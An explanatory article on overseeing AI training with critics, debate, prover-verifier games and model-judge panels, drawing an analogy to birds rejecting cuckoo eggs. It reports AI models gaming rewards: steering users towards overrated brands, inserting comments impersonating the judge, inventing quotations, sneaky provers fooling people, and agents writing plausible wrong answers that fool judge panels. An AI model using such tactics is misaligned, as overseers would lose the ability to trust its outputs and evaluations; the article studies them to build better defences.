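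The method also depends on the simulator. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's errors give the chatbot no reason to lie, because they don't depend on what the chatbot says, but the errors can still depend on what the user buys. If the simulator overrates one brand, training will reward the chatbot for steering users towards it. People in the study who bought nothing also learned nothing further, so they could not lower their second rating because a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. The booking agent that Williams and colleagues trained similarly learned to discourage users from booking.

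### Critics that tell raters where to look

Many answers have no consequences that a developer can simulate. For these, a model can point out possible flaws, since confirming a flaw is usually easier than finding one. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), such critiques helped raters find more flaws. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the team trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used it to train the critic.

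CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. It also reported more trivial or non-existent problems than they did, and versions that caught more real bugs tended to report more false ones. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the bad ones were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms.

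McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on training answers that a rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem. They did not train an agent on the assisted ratings, so they could not show that better bug detection leads to better agents.

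### A worked example of both kinds of error

Suppose a rater accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, and a critic flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones. Assume for now that the two make errors independently. For comparison, an AI checker of research papers in *To Err Is Human* (2025) found 60% of planted mistakes, and 83% of the mistakes it reported in real papers were genuine.

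If the rater rejects every flagged answer and judges the rest as before, a wrong answer gets through only when both miss it:

wrong answers accepted = 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%

correct answers rejected = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%.

A more careful rater checks each flag. Suppose this rater upholds 80% of the valid flags and 20% of the false ones, rejects the answer if the flag holds up, and otherwise judges it as before. Then

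wrong answers accepted = 0.12 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 17.6%

correct answers rejected = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.96 × 0.1 = 13.6%.

A lazy rater might simply follow the critic. The last two columns of the table show each rater's total error rate when half the answers are wrong and when a tenth are wrong.

| Use of the critic | Wrong accepted | Correct rejected | Total error, half wrong | Total error, a tenth wrong |
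|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 40% | 10% | 25% | 13% |
| Rejects every flagged answer | 12% | 28% | 20% | 26.4% |
| Checks each flag | 17.6% | 13.6% | 15.6% | 14% |
| Follows the critic | 30% | 20% | 25% | 21% |

When most answers are correct, rejecting every flagged answer doubles the total error. The careful rater does well in both cases, but the assumption that this rater upholds 80% of valid flags may be optimistic. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught only 44% of planted errors and wrongly doubted 10% of correct assessments.

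Training can also change the critic's 70%. If the agent shifts to errors that the critic never flags, a rater who follows the critic will accept every wrong answer, while a rater who still reads unflagged answers will accept 40% of them, as before.

### Debate before a weaker judge

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, usually a person or a weaker model. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews experiments up to 2024, which gave mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge, but much less when the judge could see everything.

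Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which debate helps a weaker model judge answers to coding and logic problems. One model answered a problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model judged the answer. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, compared with hearing only from the model that had answered. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Debate had no clear effect in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, so developers can probably skip the rebuttals when they only need a verdict. Five pairings are too few to establish that debate helps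 when the critic is better than the judge and the judge checks its claims, but developers can test for both conditions with little effort before training.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 human judges. The questions concerned unfamiliar science and technology, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Reading a single adviser's argument for one answer left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, with a 6.9% gain from debate and a 1.3% loss from a single adviser.

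An accuracy of 57.6% is still not far above guessing. Small groups reached 65.3% when Carro and colleagues weighted their votes after the debate by confidence. Discussion after the debate added nothing. But voting helps only if most raters lean the right way. If three people err independently and are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. The majority's accuracy falls to 35.2% if each person is right only 40% of the time. So a panel makes an exploitable bias worse once most of its members share it.

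Model judges gained less than people from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A trial with model judges is therefore a poor substitute for one with people.

Debaters can also win through rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about detective stories with known culprits. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. The rewrites moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The experiment was too small to show an effect for any single technique. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six model judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have a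 weaker effect, but training would select for persuasive speeches in much the same way.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested using debate to set the reward during training. They trained one model to act as both solver and critic on competition-style maths problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. The critic's reward was one minus the solver's. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic, and 60% of the way through training these appeared in almost all of its solutions. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic. The stable accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because a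 developer who can't check answers doesn't know when to stop training.

### Prover–verifier games

A developer can also train the agent to write answers that a weak verifier can check. In a prover–verifier game, a model called the prover plays two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that do so. The verifier learns to tell the two kinds of solution apart by training on both. This form of adversarial training needs problems with known answers.

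*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) proves that a prover-verifier game has good solutions if the verifier commits to a strategy first or both choose at once, but bad ones if the prover commits first. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), people checking solutions under time pressure became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions as training went on, and less accurate on the sneaky prover's. The game therefore also produces a model that is good at fooling people, which the developer must keep out of use.

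Even if a verifier resists the sneaky prover, it may not resist deceivers from other model families, because the definition of success covers only deceivers from the same family. Making solutions easier to check can also make them less accurate, and this loss of accuracy is known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid it by leaving the solver unchanged and training a separate translator to rewrite its solutions in checkable form.

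### When the assistant becomes a second source of exploitation

A critic that earns reward for persuading the judge can exploit the judge too. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer text. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the team weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solver and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge.

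The critic behaves this way because its reward, 1 − r, is as high for getting a correct answer rejected as for exposing a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding the critic for helping the judge reach the correct verdict. This method requires known answers, and the critic improved only slowly.

An assistant with no such incentive can still fail if it shares the rater's blind spots. The 12% in the worked example is based on the critic and the rater missing errors independently. If the rater would accept every error that the critic misses, the figure rises to 30%. The critic still flags 70% of all errors, but only a quarter of those the rater would have accepted. That last share is the one to measure, using answers whose correctness the developer already knows.

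Shared errors are a particular concern when models fill both roles. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of false claims. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found about as much overlap between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider. Using a critic from another company may therefore not help. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, so waiting for better models won't help either if that trend continues. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) argues that adding different judges doesn't solve the problem unless each commits to its own answer first.

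### Time, sources and pay

Raters need enough time to read the material, and the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading task did not have it. But extra time can also make raters more confident in a wrong answer. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 106 freelancers checked GPT-4's answers to questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Their confidence in the model's answers rose even when those answers were wrong. They finished with 73% to 74% correct, while the model alone scored 75%. A list of research questions written by the model did not help. The freelancers had recorded their own guesses before seeing the model's answers, so that precaution isn't enough. In a separate experiment, people who read arguments for both answers were more accurate when the model was wrong, though not overall.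 A developer should therefore test several time limits on questions with known answers, and pay for more time only while accuracy improves.

There is better evidence for giving raters access to sources, provided the assistant leaves out its own verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) asked people to check claims that an AI fact-checker was unsure about. Unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time, and those who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations were right 73.3%. The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when it was right but misled raters when it was wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) also found no over-reliance on explanations that focused on evidence, but warns that cherry-picked evidence could be very persuasive, so raters should be able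 to search for themselves.

These raters were most useful on cases where the AI was uncertain. Accepting the AI's confident verdicts and sending the rest to groups of raters who saw quotations gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But once the raters had practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Developers should repeat the comparison as their raters improve.

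There is only weak evidence that paying raters for accuracy helps. Liu and colleagues offered $0.50 for a correct verdict, and the rhetoric still swayed raters. Recchia and colleagues found no effect from a £6 bonus, but the bonus depended on whether another model improved by imitating the rater's questions, and nobody earned it. Their second group of freelancers could earn $15 for each correct answer. Among those who had no list of research questions, accuracy was 74% with or without this offer. Among those who had one, it was 75% with the offer and 72% without. The instructions also changed, so these differences can't be attributed to pay alone. A bonus for correct verdicts at least avoids rewarding speed or agreement, but developers shouldn't count on it to remove a bias that raters don't know they have. Choosing raters carefully may help more. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators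 who were more sceptical of AI overlooked fewer of its errors, and a short test with planted errors would let a developer find such people before hiring them.

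## Giving a model judge its own standard of comparison

Wrong AI verdicts misled the human raters who saw them. An agent's answer can similarly mislead a model judge that has nothing of its own to compare it with. Birds face a similar task when cuckoos lay eggs in their nests, because they have to decide which eggs are their own. Some compare each egg with a memory of their own eggs, while others compare it with the majority in the nest. The difference matters because many developers rely on panels of judges, which also work by comparison with a majority.

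### How birds recognise a foreign egg

A host that uses a template compares each egg with a learned or inherited standard of what its own eggs look like. A host that uses discordancy rejects whichever egg differs from the rest. In a nest with several host eggs and one foreign egg, both methods pick out the same egg. An experimenter can tell the methods apart by putting the host's own eggs in the minority. A bird with a template will still reject the foreign eggs, but a bird that relies on discordancy will reject its own.

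*Mechanisms of Avian Egg Recognition* (Rothstein, 1974) describes this test on grey catbirds, whose plain blue-green eggs look nothing like the spotted eggs of the parasitic cowbird. In 17 nests where the catbirds had either no eggs of their own or one egg among two or more foreign ones, they ejected the foreign eggs every time. Rothstein also replaced the first egg in 11 nests with an artificial cowbird egg. Three of the artificial eggs were gone by the same afternoon, although the nests held no other egg for comparison. He concluded that catbirds learn their template from the first eggs they see, so a few may learn the wrong one. Coots also pass the test. In Why Evolution Is True's *Readers' wildlife and science post* (2017), a biologist describes swapping eggs between nests until the coots' own were the rare type, and the birds still recognised them.

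Some hosts also use discordancy, which means rejecting the eggs that differ from the majority in the nest. Yang, Møller and colleagues (2014) found in *Reject the odd egg* that some ashy-throated parrotbills threw out their own eggs when these were in the minority. In *Discordancy or template based recognition*, researchers painted large brown spots on all but one of the eggs in great reed warblers' nests. The warblers rejected painted eggs in 27% of these nests and their own unpainted egg in 13%. When the researchers painted every egg, three of nine pairs still rejected some, which discordancy can't explain. Discordancy becomes more error-prone as cuckoos lay more eggs per nest, because the host's own eggs can become the minority.

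A template can also be too general. Yan, Wang and Liang (2025), in *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*, put eggs into nests before the owners had laid any. The warblers rejected all 12 plain budgerigar eggs and 10 of 12 with painted spots, so they didn't need their own eggs for comparison. But they accepted all 30 eggs from other females of their own species, whatever the stage of laying. Their template may cover the species' eggs in general rather than each female's own, though they may also accept any egg they are unsure about. In either case, a cuckoo that copied the species' eggs well enough could fool all of them. A judge that checks only whether an answer looks like a typical correct one has the same weakness.

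### Egg signatures

The fork-tailed drongo, an African songbird, has a more specific template. Each female lays one type of egg throughout her life, but the types vary between females, from plain white to reddish brown with speckles or blotches. Biologists call each female's pattern an egg signature. African cuckoo eggs cover the same range. Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023) tried to classify eggs by colour and pattern in *When perfection isn't enough*, and identified the species correctly only about two thirds of the time. But any one cuckoo egg can match only some drongos' eggs, and it usually ends up in a nest where it doesn't match.

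Lund and colleagues used a model to estimate that drongos reject 93.7% of cuckoo eggs. To build the model, they replaced one egg in each of 114 drongo nests with an egg from another drongo, usually a close match, and the owners rejected 76 of them. The model predicts rejection from the overall difference in pattern. They then paired a random cuckoo egg with a random drongo egg 1,000 times and applied the model to each pair. When they assumed instead that every female laid the average egg of her species, the model predicted only 35.9% rejection, so most of the protection comes from variation between females.

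The team had only 28 cuckoo eggs, so it advises caution about the exact figure, but it considers the contrast between the two predictions robust. If both species laid the same 16 patterns equally often, and drongos could tell all of them apart, a random cuckoo egg would match its host's pattern one time in 16, so drongos would reject 93.75% of cuckoo eggs.

A judge that works out its own answer also has a specific standard, which an agent can't meet just by looking right. Drongos are protected because their eggs vary, but the correct answer to a maths problem is the same for every judge. The judge is protected instead because an agent can match its correct answer only by finding that answer.

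### When the judge has only the agent's answer

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou tested a judge with no such standard. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered grade-school maths problems and then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training made the model more likely to give the answers it had accepted and less likely to give those it had rejected. Zhou made the model answer in a fixed format without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low and left many errors for training to act on.

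Zhou tracked true quality with a hidden-answer audit, in which a program compared each final answer with an answer key that neither the agent nor the judge saw and that played no part in training. Over training, the judge's approval on 1,319 test problems rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy slipped from 0.209 to 0.202. When Zhou rewarded the agent for matching the answer key instead, accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the gap between approval and accuracy hardly changed. The exploitation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from the training method.

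Training barely changed the number of wrong answers the agent gave, but it made them more convincing. On a sample of 128 problems, the original judge accepted 65% of the agent's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic mistakes. The rates for the full test set show that the agent's wrong answers also fooled judges that were not used in training.

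| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of the first three, all must accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the panel's best run. Averaged over three runs, the panel accepted 65% of wrong answers after training. Even in its best run, it was barely stricter than its Llama member alone.

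### What panels of judges can do

The case for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in 1785 that if voters are each right more often than not and err independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, cites a 2024 result in which panels of smaller models outperformed single large judges on six datasets. Developers have tried the same idea with reward models. Zhou cites two early studies, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) and Coste and colleagues (2024), which found that using several reward models reduces exploitation, though Eisenstein and colleagues found that it doesn't eliminate it.

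Shared errors limit what a panel can add. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel provides about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right almost always. On a second set of questions the panel scored 77.7%, well below its best member's 84.2%. Methods that weighted the judges more cleverly closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

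More accurate judges can share more of their mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, three leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.56 when they compared answers, so their votes together gave only as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the panel's equivalent from 1.9 to 3.8 independent votes, because the weaker models made different mistakes. But the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the majority of the three leading models alone, at 93.3%.

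Panels can still be useful for grading a fixed set of answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judges that outperformed each of its members at checking product data, even though it was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. Training is a harder test for a panel, because the agent's answers shift towards whatever the whole panel accepts.

### Why training defeats a panel

The judges in a panel may differ in strictness but still respond to the same thing, how plausible an answer looks. Suppose that half of an agent's wrong answers look plausible and half don't. Each judge accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the others, so its false-positive rate is 50%. Apart from this shared response to plausibility, the judges err independently. If three judges must all agree, the panel accepts

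½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 36.5%

of wrong answers, compared with 0.5³ = 12.5% if the judges had nothing in common. Now suppose that training makes every wrong answer look plausible.

| Rule | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 50% | 90% |
| Majority of three | 50% | 97.2% |
| All three must accept | 36.5% | 72.9% |

The majority rule starts out no better than a single judge and ends up worse. Requiring all three judges to agree helps, but the panel still accepts twice as many wrong answers as it did before training. Adding judges would help only if each had a reasonable chance of rejecting plausible answers. If each accepted 99% of them, a panel of ten would still accept about 90%.

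Zhou proves this more generally, for any voting rule under which an extra vote to accept can't turn an acceptance into a rejection. If every judge becomes more likely to accept an answer as it looks more plausible, the panel does too, and if every judge's acceptance rate approaches 100%, so does the panel's. The proof doesn't cover a judge that rejects plausible answers for some other reason, such as having run the code or solved the problem itself.

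Zhou's measurements fit this account. If the three judges had erred independently, the panel's false-positive rate would have been the product of their separate rates, 24% before training and 47% after. The actual rates were 44% and 55%. Shared errors therefore made the panel much weaker than it appeared even before training, and training then raised every judge's false-positive rate. Independent judges would have helped only modestly after training, because the panel would still have accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

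Zhou then used the panel as the reward, requiring answers to satisfy all three judges. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, with no change in accuracy. The false-positive rate of a 14-billion-parameter judge outside the panel also rose, from 56% to 85%. The agent had learned to write errors that were convincing in general, not just to those three judges. A developer who uses a panel as a stronger reward therefore can't get an independent check by holding back one more judge of the same kind.

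### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to work out the answer for itself was not enough in Zhou's experiment. The judge already had that instruction, and after Zhou added another, to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers on the sample of 128 problems.

Requiring the judge to write down its own answer first, and to accept the agent's only if the two matched, cut the false-positive rate from 0.719 to 0.012, even though the judge could still see the agent's answer. In a sample of this size, that is about one wrong answer accepted. A Llama judge following the same procedure accepted 3.5% of wrong answers. Zhou also tried hiding the agent's answer while the judge solved the problem. On all 1,319 problems, this judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

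Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency of a judgement to stay close to a value seen beforehand. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gives the classic example, in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the UN. The estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Similarly, an agent's answer can become the starting point for the judge's calculation. Zhou's judge could solve about 93% of the problems alone, so lack of ability doesn't explain its errors.

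In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 11 judges on 21 tasks, using ordinary answers that no one had optimised against a judge. Whether a judge could solve a problem was only weakly related to whether it correctly judged another model's answer to that problem. All 11 judges were too generous, and the share of answers they marked as correct was between 11 and 22 percentage points above the true share. When the judges used their own answers as references, the correlation between solving and judging rose by an average of 0.35. This makes a judge's ability easier to predict, but the judge is also likely to go wrong where its own answer is wrong.

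*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that a 2024 benchmark called LLMBar already included prompts that had judges write a reference answer first. Zhou's contribution is to show how much this matters once an agent has trained against the judge. The rule for accepting answers probably matters as much as having the judge answer first. Guessing first did not protect the freelancers Recchia and colleagues studied, but they could change their minds, whereas Zhou's judge had to reject any answer that didn't match its own.

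When used as the training reward, the judge that solved each problem without seeing the agent's answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented exploitation, but the agent's accuracy stayed roughly flat. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma as the agent, Gemma exploited an ordinary judge in three of five runs. The new reward kept the false-positive rate near 0.5% in the three runs where Zhou tried it, although one of those had shown no exploitation under the ordinary judge either.

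Zhou did not train an agent against the version in which the judge can still see the agent's answer. An agent trained this way might learn to write solutions that lead the judge to make the same mistake before the judge commits to its own answer. Withholding the agent's answer prevents this. It can also save compute, because the judge can solve each problem once and use the result to grade every answer.

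### Two limits on the damage

Two simple bounds show how far approval can depart from accuracy. Let a be the agent's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate, and m the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge accepts a share 1 − m of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so

approval = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f.

Subtracting accuracy gives

gap = approval − a = (1 − a)f − am.

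Since f can't exceed 1 and m can't be negative, the gap is at most 1 − a. A judge can overstate the accuracy of an agent that is right 20% of the time by at most 80 percentage points, and by at most 10 if the agent is right 90% of the time.

| Task and agent | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths without long reasoning, 4B | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
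| Maths without long reasoning, 8B | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Maths with full reasoning, 4B | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Factual questions, 4B | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

This bound mostly follows from the fact that approval can't exceed 100%, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The only other assumption is that accuracy doesn't fall during training, which lets a developer calculate the bound in advance. The more useful finding is that training came close to the bound when the agent was usually wrong. Zhou also ranks settings by the judge's initial false-positive rate multiplied by the agent's error rate. This product resembles exposure but doesn't distinguish between errors.

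The other bound applies to a judge that answers independently and accepts only an exact match. Let s be the share of problems it solves correctly, among those the agent gets wrong. To accept a wrong answer, the judge must produce the same wrong answer itself, and it can't do that more often than it makes mistakes. Therefore

f ≤ 1 − s.

With s = 0.93, the false-positive rate can't exceed 0.07. By the formula for the gap, the judge could then overstate an agent's 20% accuracy by at most 0.8 × 0.07, or 5.6 percentage points, instead of 80.

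Developers can also use this bound to test whether a judge answers independently. The judge that Zhou told to recompute the answer had a false-positive rate of 0.719, ten times the bound, so it can't have been answering independently. A developer can test any judge this way by giving it problems with known answers and measuring how often it solves them alone and how often it accepts wrong answers.

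### When answering first does not help

The judge has to be able to solve the task. Zhou tested this on programming problems without further training. A 1.7-billion-parameter agent wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, the judge picked the one it rated highest, and hidden tests showed which programs worked. When the judge was the same model as the agent, its approval of the chosen programs exceeded their true pass rate by 0.59, compared with 0.20 when there was only one program per problem. The true pass rate hardly changed, rising from 27% with one program to 29% with 16.

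| Judge | Gap when scoring the program directly | Gap when committing to its own solution first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.378 | 0.227 |

Answering first made the 1.7B judge worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. It helped the 8B judge, and a 14B judge did no better. The same method can therefore protect against one agent and fail against another that works on harder problems. It is least useful when an agent is trying problems that no available judge can solve, which is also when developers most need help.

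The judge's errors must also differ from the agent's. In Zhou's maths experiment, a judge that erred on 7% of problems accepted only about 1% of wrong answers, so its mistakes matched the agent's roughly one time in six. If the two models share training data, they may agree on wrong answers more often. Training can also increase the overlap, because the agent earns reward for reproducing the judge's mistakes. The bound still holds when errors overlap, but it may offer little protection. A judge that solves 93% of all problems might solve only 60% of those the agent gets wrong, since these tend to be harder, and its false-positive rate could then reach 40%.

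When the judge is wrong and the agent is right, the rule penalises the correct answer. A developer can reduce this risk by having the judge solve each problem several times and leaving out problems where its answers differ. This won't catch a mistake the judge makes every time, and training will teach the agent that mistake.

Finally, the answers have to be comparable. Programs are harder to compare than numbers because two correct programs can look quite different. In the programming experiment, the judge first sketched an algorithm and then had to decide whether the agent's program was right, so the exact-match bound no longer applied. This probably explains why even the larger judges overstated the pass rate by more than 20 percentage points. Having the judge write a complete runnable solution instead of a sketch made little difference.

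### Committing to a standard for open-ended work

A request for an essay or medical advice has no single correct answer for a judge to match. Zhou suggests that the judge could instead commit to a rubric (a list of criteria) or a set of executable tests, but leaves this to future work. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses one such procedure as a baseline. The judge first reads only the user's prompt, outlines what a strong answer would cover and how answers are likely to fail, and writes four to seven criteria that it can check separately. It then sees the two answers it has to compare.

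This stops an answer from influencing the choice of criteria, but the judge still has to decide whether the answer meets them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how an agent learns to exploit that decision. They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on medical and science questions, each with a rubric fixed in advance. One model judge decided which criteria each answer met, and this determined the reward. Every 25 training steps, the team counted the criteria that this judge had newly accepted as met but three stronger judges all rejected.

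With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims that the answers never stated, and treated related topics as the required ones. More precise criteria might prevent some of these errors. For example, a developer could split a criterion that asks for both a diagnosis and a reason into two, so that an answer with only one of them can't earn full credit.

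A rubric also leaves out some of what makes an answer good. After the agent was trained with the stronger judge, three leading models preferred its answers when they used the rubric and the original model's answers when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and the rubrics did little to discourage those losses. The models' preference without a rubric shows that committing to a standard early doesn't guarantee a good standard, though it doesn't prove that the answers got worse overall, because judges without a rubric may have had biases of their own.

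Developers can also give the judge a reference answer, as *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* did with 13 models on five datasets. But open-ended tasks have many good answers, so a judge that rejects everything different from the reference will reject good work. If it instead accepts any answer that seems as good, it is judging plausibility again. Many open-ended answers contain parts with definite answers, such as a dose, a date or the result of a calculation. The judge can work these out before it reads the agent's text and require an exact match, then grade the rest with a rubric, which offers weaker protection.

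## Choosing how strict the evaluator should be

A judge that accepts only exact matches will reject some correct answers along with the wrong ones. When an evaluator can't always tell good outputs from bad ones, a stricter threshold makes it reject more of both. Only better evidence can reduce wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances at the same time. The best threshold depends on how common bad outputs are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

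### Deriving the best threshold

Suppose a bird is looking at an egg that might be foreign. Let p be the rate of parasitism, which is the chance that the egg is foreign before she looks at it. Let R be the harm from rejecting one of her own eggs, and A the harm from accepting a foreign one. The evidence ratio is the chance that a foreign egg would look like this, divided by the chance that one of her own would.

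After she looks, the odds that the egg is foreign are the evidence ratio times p/(1 − p). Rejecting is cheaper when these odds times A exceed R, so she should reject the egg when

evidence ratio > (1 − p)R / (pA).

With R = 1 and A = 5, the threshold is 3.8 if 5% of eggs are foreign and 0.47 if 30% are. At 30%, she should reject even some eggs that look more like her own than like a cuckoo's.

To see how this affects the error rates, suppose she judges eggs by one measurement. It averages 0 for her own eggs and 2 for foreign ones, and for each kind it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

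| Threshold set for | Own eggs rejected | Foreign eggs accepted | Average cost per egg at 5% parasitism | Average cost per egg at 30% parasitism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% parasitism | 5% | 37% | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| 30% parasitism | 27% | 8% | 0.28 | 0.31 |

At 5% parasitism, the best policy accepts more than a third of the foreign eggs. Using the wrong threshold roughly doubles the loss in either case.

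Many model judges report a probability that an answer is correct. If that probability is accurate and already reflects how common bad answers are, the rule simplifies to rejecting an answer when the chance that it is wrong exceeds R/(R + A), which is one in six for the values of R and A above.

### Why hosts tolerate some foreign eggs

In 1989 the biologist H. Kern Reeve worked out how animals should set such thresholds in situations such as guarding a nest or searching for a mate. *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 361 papers that cited this work. Only 45 had taken a prediction directly from Reeve's models. About 80% of these supported the prediction, and another 11% partly supported it. Honeybees, for example, admit more bees from other colonies when nectar is plentiful and robbery does them less harm. Reeve co-wrote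 the review, and most of the tests concerned just one of his models.

Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, calculated when it pays reed warblers to reject a cuckoo egg that closely matches their own. A pair that accepts every egg keeps its full clutch of four if no cuckoo has visited, and loses everything if one has. A pair that tries to reject the cuckoo egg picks the wrong egg 30% of the time and again loses everything. The other 70% of the time it ends up with 2.5 eggs on average, because the cuckoo removed one egg when it laid and the warblers tend to break some of their own when they throw the cuckoo's out. The average is 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 eggs. But rejecters also make mistakes in nests without a cuckoo egg, which reduces their average there from 4 to about 3.6. Rejecting is therefore better only when

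1.75p > 0.4(1 − p),

or when cuckoos lay in more than about 19% of nests. Across Britain they lay in about 6% of reed warbler nests, and the warblers accepted 97% of well-matched model eggs.

The warblers also adjust their defences as the risk changes. At Wicken Fen in England, cuckoos laid in 24% of reed warbler nests in 1985 but only 1% in 2012. Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*, report that the warblers rejected 31 of 42 poorly matched model eggs in 1985–86 and 11 of 59 in 2012. They mobbed other enemies about as often as before, so they had not become less defensive overall. Davies had earlier concluded that the decline in rejection up to 1997 was too fast for genetic change, which suggests that individual birds were adjusting their behaviour.

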